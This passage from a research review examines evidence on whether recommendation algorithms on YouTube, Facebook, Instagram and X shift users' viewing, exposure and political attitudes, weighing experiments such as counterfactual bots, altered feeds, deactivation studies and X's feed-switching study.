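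The experiment is a much better test than a comparison of different people, but it doesn't fully separate the user from the recommender, because the real people had been using YouTube's recommendations too. It compares a person with a recommender to a recommender alone. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose one of them 10% of the time, while a determined far-right viewer might choose one every time. The researchers will attribute the whole difference to the viewer's preferences, even though the viewer may have found the videos only because YouTube recommended them. The recommender might also have helped to form those preferences in earlier years. The results are strong evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations after 2019 did not make viewing more extreme, but weaker evidence about what those viewers would have watched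 on a site with no recommender.

The methods also had practical limits. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, the records left out viewing on phones, and each video was given its channel's political score.

The researchers used the same method to test how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's interests change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right content. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Its average score was roughly neutral after 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

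Rystrøm looked for signs that Amazon's recommender made it harder for customers to change their tastes. On YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the sidebar does little to hinder a viewer who wants to stop watching far-right content, and the homepage hinders them only somewhat. But the study used bots that were programmed to switch. A real person would have to pass over the far-right videos that YouTube was still recommending in the meantime.

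### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 participants to test whether recommendations change what people think, which none of the studies above tested. Two of them, Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, had worked on the 2018 simulation of homogenization.

The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about a political issue. In the first three experiments, participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of an assigned video before choosing the next one from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos in all. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube's own but altered the mix, so that the number of videos on the same side as the one just watched was three out of four in the slanted version and two in the balanced version. Participants answered questions about the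 issue a week before the session and again straight after it.

| Experiment | Issue | Participants | Start | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | 2,583 | June 2021 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 2 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | April 2022 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 3 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | April 2022 | Slanted or balanced recommendations |
| 4 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | May 2024 | Videos of constant or increasing extremity |

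The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In each of the first three experiments, they compared slanted with balanced recommendations separately for four groups: liberals, conservatives, moderates who started with a liberal video and moderates who started with a conservative one. Ten of these twelve comparisons showed no statistically significant effect on opinions about the issue. In the other two, both from the third experiment, slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

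The estimates are precise enough to rule out large immediate effects. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the 95% confidence interval goes no higher than 0.04, which would equal 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The researchers calculate that the first three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. They write in their abstract that more partisan recommendations had "no detectable polarizing effects". That is slightly too strong given the two exceptions, but the experiments generally found very small effects or none.

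This is less surprising given how little the recommendations changed what people watched. Slanted recommendations increased the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person made at most four choices, so the increase was about a quarter of a video per liberal and half a video per conservative. In one sense, this small change is part of the finding, since people behaved this way when most of their options came from one side. But someone who uses YouTube every day makes thousands of such choices, and the experiments didn't measure what an extra half a video in every four would do over several years.

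The researchers detected persuasion when the difference in viewing was larger. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, there was no clear difference. A video can therefore shift opinions a little, at least for a few minutes, and slanted recommendations may help preserve that shift by leading people to more videos on the same side.

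The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole claim. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Liu and colleagues compare the fixed series to YouTube's Autoplay or to Shorts, its feed of short videos, where viewers don't choose the next video. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. As before, moderates shifted modestly depending on which side the videos took. The researchers had to create the increasingly extreme series artificially, because the recommendations they had collected from YouTube for extreme videos were, on average, slightly more moderate.

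Liu and colleagues stress that they tested only short exposure. The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is very short compared with the months or years over which people are supposed to fall into rabbit holes. It is long for research of this kind, though, as the median exposure was 101 seconds in the persuasion experiments they reviewed from the same journal. The final survey came straight after the videos, so the small effects might have faded within days or accumulated with more viewing. The researchers also can't rule out larger effects on a small group of susceptible people, and the recommendations they collected were not personalized.

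The choice of issues also matters, because the strongest claims are about subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines, which the researchers understandably avoided for ethical reasons. They studied issues such as the minimum wage, on which few people worry that YouTube will radicalize anyone. The 2023 preprint, Liu, Baum and colleagues' *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among its funding sources. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, not YouTube, but it still has an interest in the conclusion.

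### Feeding the recommender balanced news

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, changed the recommendations on people's own accounts for longer. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for a month. The extension recorded their normal use for a week. For the next two weeks, some users' extensions played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a background tab, which added the videos to their viewing history without their having to watch them. The extension showed other users a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and changed nothing for the rest.

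The researchers had first tested the background videos on 8,600 automated viewers that replayed real people's histories, to find out how many videos they needed and how often to play them.

The background videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it. People's recommendations and viewing also became more politically balanced, especially among conservatives, and these changes outlasted the two weeks. The banner had no observable effect. The background videos didn't reduce the time people spent on YouTube, so a company could presumably recommend more news without losing much engagement.

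This is direct evidence of a feedback loop on a real service. The extension changed people's viewing records, the recommender responded to those records, and people responded to the new recommendations. Yu and colleagues found that recommendations influenced people's later viewing more strongly than their viewing influenced later recommendations. This seems to conflict with the conclusion from the counterfactual bots that preferences are the main influence on what people watch, but the two experiments concern different choices. A committed far-right viewer may seek out far-right videos whatever YouTube recommends, while someone who mostly watches sport may watch a news report on the homepage that they would never have searched for.

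People watched more news, and more varied news, but the researchers detected no change in their affective polarization, support for democratic norms, political participation or ability to tell true claims from false ones. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, recommendations changed what people watched more readily than what they thought. However, the researchers tested balanced news, so their results are only indirect evidence about extreme videos. Conspiracy videos might increase polarization even if moderate reporting doesn't reduce it.

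### Viewers who became more extreme

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) start with people whose views became more extreme and examine what they had been watching, whereas most of this research starts with recommendations and looks for their effects. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months in between. Each survey asked about two of five issues, such as abortion and immigration. One question was whether people would keep supporting an organization that fought for their beliefs about abortion even if it sometimes resorted to violence.

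The researchers classed people as more extreme if the rise in their score on either issue was more than one standard deviation above the average change. Among those with enough viewing history to analyse, 52 became more extreme and 286 were unchanged. Over the year, the videos watched by those who became more extreme contained 13% more language expressing grievance and 6.8% more angry language.

But between the first and last quarters of the year, angry language fell by 31% and grievance by 20% in the videos watched by people who became more extreme. Angry language rose by 11% in the videos watched by people whose views stayed the same. We would expect the opposite if a rabbit hole of increasingly angry videos were radicalizing people.

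The differences are also less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. To compare the groups, the researchers repeatedly picked a random person and then a random video from that person's history, which stops the heaviest viewers from dominating the results. But the tests treat thousands of picks as independent observations, even though the picks for one group came from only 52 people. A few unusual viewers in a group that small could produce a difference of 6.8%.

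Chandio and Nithyanand also looked at the channels that each group particularly favoured. Those popular with people who became more extreme produced videos with 39.8% more angry language, a much larger difference than in overall viewing. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched. With anger, however, the influence seemed to run in both directions among people who became more extreme, which suggests that creators were also responding to their audience.

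Chandio and Nithyanand had no record of what YouTube recommended, so they can't say how much the recommender contributed. But creators depend on it to reach viewers, and they may make angrier videos if those get more engagement. The recommender could then make YouTube more extreme by changing the videos available to everyone, without leading any individual viewer down a rabbit hole. Neither the counterfactual bots nor the opinion experiments could detect this, since both used existing videos.

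## Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election

A Facebook feed consists mainly of posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a recommender decides their order. A conservative may read little liberal news there because her friends rarely share it, because the ranking places it low or because she scrolls past it. In 2015 Facebook's researchers tried to measure the effect of each. During the 2020 election the company, now called Meta, worked with academics to alter the feeds of thousands of consenting users to test whether their politics changed.

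### Friends, ranking and clicks in 2015

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, studied 10.1 million American adults who stated their politics on their profiles. For six months from July 2014, they tracked links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs. They called a story cross-cutting if the people who shared it leaned the opposite way politically from the reader.

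If people had got their news from random Facebook users, about 45% of the stories liberals saw and about 40% of those conservatives saw would have been cross-cutting. Among the stories their friends actually shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. Ranking then made a cross-cutting story less likely to appear than a like-minded one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. After adjusting for position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they were shown than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

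The effect of ranking was small compared with the effect of friends. Suppose a liberal's choice of friends has already reduced the share of cross-cutting stories she could see from 45% to 24%. If ranking then makes those stories 8% less likely to appear than the others, their share of her feed falls to about 22.5%.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limit their exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. Their figures for ranking and clicks support this for conservatives but not for liberals. The averages that Facebook (2015) published for the two groups together don't show this difference. In those averages, cross-cutting stories made up 29.5% of the hard news that friends shared, 28.9% of what people saw and 24.9% of what they clicked on.

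Critics objected first to the sample. In *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, Hargittai (2015) pointed out that only 9% of adult American users stated their politics, and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements. That left about 4% of users, and the study also excluded people who logged in fewer than four days a week. People who state their politics probably read political news differently from people who don't.

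The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample was 25% of active American adults. The 25% and 4% figures must refer to different populations, since the sample of 10.1 million people is 25% of about 40 million and 4% of about 250 million. The researchers accepted that their data could not describe the whole public, but argued that committed liberals and conservatives were the people most relevant to worries about echo chambers.

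Christian Sandvig made a more fundamental objection in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015). Users choose from what the ranking has already filtered. Both steps narrow what people read, so it makes little sense to treat one as an alternative to the other. The ranking also took account of which websites a person had clicked on before, so it partly reflected the user's earlier behaviour, which was itself partly a response to earlier rankings. Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers, later conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that their comparison had ignored the systems that recommend new friends. If Facebook suggested some of a liberal's liberal friends, its recommenders were also partly responsible for the drop from 45% to 24%.

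### Three altered feeds

The 2015 study measured what people saw and clicked on, but not what they thought. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study added surveys and random assignment. Seventeen academics worked on it with Meta's researchers, and they planned 16 papers, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. The first four appeared in July 2023. Three reported experiments in which the researchers altered people's feeds for three months around the election.

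Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 people, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, agreed to take part in the experiment on reshared posts. These volunteers were heavy users; those whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user.

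Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues ran two of the experiments. In one, they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. In the other, they removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), covered 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, the researchers lowered the ranking of posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's politics.

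The table compares the three on Facebook. "Like-minded" and "cross-cutting" describe the politics of whoever posted the item, or of their audience, so a conservative's holiday photos count as like-minded content for a conservative user.

| Feed | Like-minded content | Cross-cutting content | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 21% less |
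| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 5% less |
| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% | 27.9% | No clear change |

The chronological feed reduced both like-minded and cross-cutting content because it showed people more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. Other effects were larger. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed. Political content rose by 15%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content rose by less, and uncivil posts did not decrease. People with the chronological feed spent some of the time they saved on other services. Iyer reports that they spent about two more hours on TikTok and nearly six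 more on YouTube over the whole study.

Removing reshared posts cut the political news participants saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. It also reduced participants' knowledge of the news, although IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) notes some uncertainty about whether this would hold for all users. Reshares evidently carried much of both the reliable and the unreliable news that people saw.

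A later paper from the project, *How Deceptive Online Networks Reached Millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), illustrates the second of these. It examines 49 networks of accounts that concealed who was running them. According to the summary in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, the networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of active American adults there. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, and much of their reach came from unconnected accounts that reshared their posts.

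Nyhan and colleagues changed the political mix of people's feeds the most. On a typical day, participants with ordinary feeds saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Those with altered feeds saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Much of the replacement content came from sources on neither side, whose share of the feed rose from 25.6% to 35.9%.

People clicked on, liked and shared less like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but they partly compensated by responding more often to the like-minded posts they did see. The chance that they would comment on or reshare such a post rose by 0.13 standard deviations. They also became slightly less likely to respond to each cross-cutting post. A recommender trained only on response rates might therefore predict a stronger preference for like-minded posts and start showing more of them again.

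### No detectable change in polarization

None of the three experiments detected an effect on affective polarization or on people's positions on political issues. In the first two, Guess and colleagues also found no significant change in other key political attitudes.

Nyhan and colleagues give the most detail on how large an effect they could have missed. They tested eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (s.d.) of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of the outcomes. If the gap between people's warmth for their own party and for the other had a standard deviation of 40 points on the 100-point scale (an invented figure), an effect of 0.12 s.d. would be about five points, and one of 0.03 s.d. about one point.

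The eighth estimate, of how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 s.d., with bounds just above zero (0.001) and at 0.111. If this was more than chance, seeing fewer like-minded posts made people slightly more consistent with their own side. The estimate was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Nor were any of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong political views or people who had previously seen a lot of like-minded content.

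One reason for the lack of effect may be that Facebook already showed people little politics. For the median American user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. People also heard about the election from television, friends and other websites, so even a large change to the feed may have changed only a small part of what they heard.

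Nyhan and colleagues say that adding like-minded content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. They chose to remove it for ethical reasons. Their participants had also used Facebook before the experiment, often for years, so three months with a different feed may have come too late to reverse any effects of the old one. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the change depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

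### Did ranking separate liberals from conservatives?

The fourth paper of 2023, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, returned to the question from 2015 with a far better sample. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues used data on 208 million American adults from September 2020 to February 2021. For about 640,000 political news links, they compared three audiences: people who could have seen the link because of their friends, Pages and groups; people who saw it; and people who clicked on it or otherwise responded.

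Their segregation index is the average conservative share of the audience for news that conservatives see, minus the same average for news that liberals see. If those shares are 65% and 30%, the index is 0.35, which was roughly its value for websites as people encountered them on Facebook. Content from pages and groups was more segregated than posts by individual users. The far right of the distribution was also more isolated than the left. Of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though few links were rated false.

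González-Bailón and colleagues reported that segregation was higher among the people who saw political news on Facebook than among those who could have seen it, which suggests that ranking was separating people. Messing disputes this, pointing out that the increase appears when the researchers group links by website, but not when they treat each link separately.

The segregation index can depend heavily on whether audiences are grouped by website or by individual story. Suppose a video site has two clips, one watched by 100 conservatives and the other by 100 liberals. The index is 0 when measured by website, because everyone visits a site whose audience is half conservative, but 1 when measured by clip, because no conservative watches the same clip as a liberal. Sites such as YouTube host a lot of material from both sides, so a website-level analysis makes the news people could have seen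 look more mixed than it was. If the ranking then favours other sites over YouTube, segregation will seem to rise even though the individual stories are no more divided than before.

Messing's argument is more convincing, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that analysis by website understates segregation. The link-level average does hide some variation, because ranking slightly increased segregation for links posted by users and Pages but reduced it for links posted in groups. Messing also notes that ranking seemed to show both sides more liberal content, so conservatives saw more from the other side than their connections shared and liberals saw less. In 2015, ranking had reduced cross-cutting news for both sides.

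According to Messing, the chronological experiment's supplementary results show that Facebook's ordinary ranking gave people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. This is compatible with the table above, where ranking raised like-minded content from 48.1% to 53.7%, because the table counts all content, including family photos. Neither comparison covers Facebook's recommendations of friends, Pages and groups. Those recommendations helped determine which posts were available to rank, and González-Bailón and colleagues found the most segregation in Pages and groups.

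### Emergency measures and Meta's influence

For part of the study, Meta's algorithm included emergency "break the glass" measures, which the company introduced around the election to limit the spread of false claims. Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that these changes made the ordinary algorithm look better than it was. The chronological experiment compared chronological feeds with ordinary ones, which for part of that time contained less misinformation than they normally would.

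Another paper from the project, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook during the US 2020 Election* (2024), makes this plausible. It tracked posts that people reshared at least 100 times. According to Iyer, views of the most widely reshared misinformation fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time the measures took effect.

The 69% rise in untrustworthy content was from 2.6% of the algorithmic feed to 4.4% of the chronological one. If the algorithm would normally have shown people 4% (an invented figure), the rise would have been only 10%. So the experiment is a poor guide to whether Facebook's ranking usually protects people from misinformation.

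The criticism's implications for polarization are less clear. A more typical algorithm might have been more divisive, and switching it off might then have reduced polarization more. However, the chronological feed substantially changed the amount of uncivil and untrustworthy content people saw, and still had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Those two changes could have cancelled out, since one might calm people and the other inflame them. This objection applies less to the like-minded experiment, which reduced both uncivil content and content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

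Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block publication. The lead academics took no money from Meta, registered their analysis plans before they had the data and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed as an observer, judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

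That kind of influence would affect which questions the researchers thought to ask and which data they knew existed, but it wouldn't show up as a false result. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiments without the company's help.

Meta quickly interpreted the findings in its own favour. Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they add to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. This is a fair description of three experiments that detected no such effect, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the features are harmless. *Science* erred in the other direction by describing the algorithms on its cover as "Wired to Split". Messing, who worked at Facebook until January 2020 and had argued for this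 form of collaboration, criticizes both interpretations. He says the data are too noisy to detect small effects that might compound over time.

### News from the other side

An earlier experiment did find that news on Facebook could change how people felt about the other party. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets on the platform. People who accepted saw more of those outlets' posts and visited more news sites with the same slant. News from the other side made participants less hostile to the opposing party, but it didn't change their political opinions.

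Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from an outlet on the other political side, even when they had subscribed to it. This is more direct evidence about ranking than the 2015 comparison, because the experiment randomly assigned which subscriptions people were offered. It suggests that the algorithm could sustain affective polarization by showing people less of the news that would have reduced it.

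Nyhan and colleagues may have found no effect from increasing cross-cutting content because they changed the mix of everything in the feed, whereas Levy's experiment added news. Their figures imply that participants with altered feeds saw about 71 cross-cutting items a day, compared with 55 for the others. If news made up 6.7% of the additional 16, as it did of the median user's feed, they saw roughly one more news item a day from the other side. The rest would have been posts about things like birthdays and recipes. Levy's participants had also chosen to follow a news outlet, and they saw its posts in 2018 rather than in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign.

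The wider evidence on showing people more content from the other party is also mixed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note that field experiments have found both increases and decreases in polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans designed their simulated users to become more polarized whenever they saw an opposing post, whereas Levy's participants became less polarized.

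### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* tested Facebook's influence more drastically, by having people deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news and scored lower on an index of political polarization. But as Messing points out, the index included how much news people saw from their own side, which most political scientists would treat as a possible cause of polarization rather than part of it. Without that item, the effect on the index was no longer statistically significant. The effect on affective polarization was not significant in the original analysis either.

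The 2020 project repeated the test with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the groups had different incentives for the remaining five. The main analysis covered people who had used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day.

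| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization, Facebook | −0.031 s.d. | −0.062 to −0.000 |
| Affective polarization, Instagram | −0.030 s.d. | −0.064 to 0.003 |

The second row is for people who left Instagram instead. Neither estimate was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, though the Facebook result had narrowly passed the usual threshold beforehand. They concluded that if access to Facebook contributes to polarization, the effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up.

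Leaving Facebook had clearer effects on what people knew. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 s.d. People may also have become better at telling true claims from misinformation, by 0.042 s.d., but this result was not statistically significant after the adjustment. A working paper from April 2025 reports that people who left Facebook were slightly happier and less anxious or depressed, by 0.060 s.d. on a combined index. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during the French presidential election of 2022, whose results on news knowledge and well-being agreed with those of the earlier studies.

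These experiments remove much more than a recommender. Someone who leaves Facebook also loses their friends' posts, their groups and most of the news they came across by accident. Some of these may make people more partisan and others less so. Messing suggests, for example, that people who know less about politics are less sure where their party stands, and so less likely to take its side. A fall in polarization after leaving might come partly from knowing less about politics, so it would not show that the ranking had been dividing people.

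## X: switching the algorithmic feed on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiments may have come too late to detect a lasting change that happened when people first started using an algorithmic feed. To detect such a change, researchers need to switch the feed on for people who aren't already using it.

In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on one feed or the other. They worked without X's cooperation, so the company had no influence over the study's design.

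### Two experiments in one

The polling company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 4,965 completed a survey in July 2023 and another about seven weeks later. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, whichever they had been using, and offered $2.50 to those who stuck to it and took the second survey.

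The study included two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 had to stay. The difference in outcomes between these groups is the effect of switching the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 had to stay. Comparing these two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm off.

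The table shows how the four groups answered three of the political questions at the end.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
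| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more conservative answers than those who stayed on the chronological one. They put more emphasis on issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Each person's score for this runs from 0 to 1 in steps of a third, so the rise of 4.7 points (0.047) is equivalent to about 14 in every 100 people moving up one step. Those who switched were also more likely to object to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

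Switching the algorithmic feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current news. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 55th percentile. Engagement rose by 0.14 s.d. Switching the feed on had no detectable effect on an index of partisanship and affective polarization, which changed by −0.004 s.d.

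Switching the algorithmic feed off had no comparable effect. The combined index of attitudes moved 0.017 s.d. in the conservative direction, which is not distinguishable from zero. The published P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 that would have fully reversed the effect of switching the feed on. This comparison had three times as many people as the switching-on comparison, so a lack of data doesn't explain the missing effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 s.d., which was not statistically significant.

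### Following new accounts and keeping them

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows them posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of them. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still follow the new accounts. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, calls this a "ratchet effect" in an interview with T-invariant's *Social Networks*, a science news site.

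To study what the algorithm promotes, the researchers used a browser extension that some participants installed. It saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, and a language model classified the posts. The researchers collected 268,532 posts from each feed for the same people.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
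| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts relative to the chronological feed, but liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. It also favoured posts that were already popular. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

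The algorithm raised the shares of liberal and conservative activists in the feed by about three percentage points each. But when the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study, switching the algorithm on had led people to follow more accounts belonging to conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, and no more belonging to liberal ones. Among people who had begun on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts they followed.

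The chronological feeds provide the most direct evidence that these new accounts matter. The extension recorded what each participant's chronological feed would have contained, even for those using the algorithmic one. The chronological feed shows only followed accounts, so the algorithm can affect it only by changing whom people follow. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts in this feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. The share by conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. Neither difference existed before the experiment.

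A few new accounts can change a feed this much if they post often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day, then adds three activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists are 3% of the accounts but supply 23% of the posts.

The estimates are imprecise, though. The 95% interval for conservative activists runs from 1.0 to 11.3 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the experiment. If a quarter of them had begun on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, this comparison would involve fewer than 150 people. The estimates from follow lists are somewhat more precise, with 556 people in the switching-on comparison.

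### Persistence, or different people?

Participants had chosen their original feed themselves. This makes the two experiments harder to compare, although it biases neither, because the researchers assigned feeds at random within each group. People on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. They had also deliberately avoided the default. If such people react more strongly to new content, switching the algorithm on would affect them and switching it off would not affect people who started on the algorithmic feed, even if the algorithm's effects never lasted.

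Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other in age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the results barely changed. They say they cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

The table of answers offers some support for persistence. The three groups that had used the algorithm at any point gave similar answers, and only the people who had stayed on the chronological feed differed. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people's views within weeks and the change lasts. But the pattern relies heavily on the group that stayed on the chronological feed, which had 626 people. The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end of the experiment, so they couldn't check whether that group was already less conservative on those questions at the start. Random assignment makes a large initial difference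 unlikely, and the result for the combined index would be rare by chance (P = 0.004). The results for individual questions are less secure, with P values mostly around 0.02.

Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from two different groups of people, newcomers to the algorithm whose views shifted and established users whose views stayed the same when it was switched off. No one in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Some coverage went further than the researchers did, with Nature Asia reporting that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed" and T-invariant calling the shift irreversible in its headline. In the T-invariant interview, Zhuravskaya says that the researchers cannot claim to know how long the shift lasts. Returning the 580 newcomers to the chronological feed for a few months and then surveying them again would have tested persistence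 directly.

Compliance is a smaller problem. The researchers could observe feed use only for people who had installed the extension, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. Some may have exaggerated, but the main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, not the one they used, so people who ignored their assignment would tend to make the effect look smaller. Participants who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the results.

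### Moving right without moving apart

A shift in one direction is different from polarization. The distance between Democrats and Republicans would stay the same if everyone became more conservative by the same amount, but it would change if only one side moved.

In this experiment, the effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The algorithm may therefore have slightly increased ideological polarization, the distance between the two sides' opinions. For example, if Democrats stay at an average of 20 on a conservatism scale from 0 to 100 while everyone else moves from 60 to 63, the gap grows from 40 to 43. The finding of no effect on polarization doesn't rule this out, because it refers only to party loyalty and feelings towards the other party. But Gauthier and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to test differences between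 the parties reliably.

The share of conservative posts in people's feeds doesn't explain why only Republicans and independents changed their opinions. The algorithm raised that share more for Democrats, from 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed to 9.3%, than for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that a message works best on people already inclined to accept it: "You can mostly persuade those who are in doubt." Another possibility is that the source of a post matters more than its political side, since the algorithm replaced news outlets with activists and promoted activists from the user's own side most strongly.

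Gauthier and colleagues argue that the persistence of the algorithm's effects may explain why switching to a chronological feed had no detectable political effect on Facebook and Instagram, since that experiment resembled the switching-off half of theirs. Persistence could explain why people's positions on issues didn't change. It isn't needed to explain why affective polarization didn't change, because on X it stayed the same even when people switched the algorithm on. Affective polarization may be slow to change, although Piccardi and colleagues did shift it on X by moving hostile posts up or down the feed.

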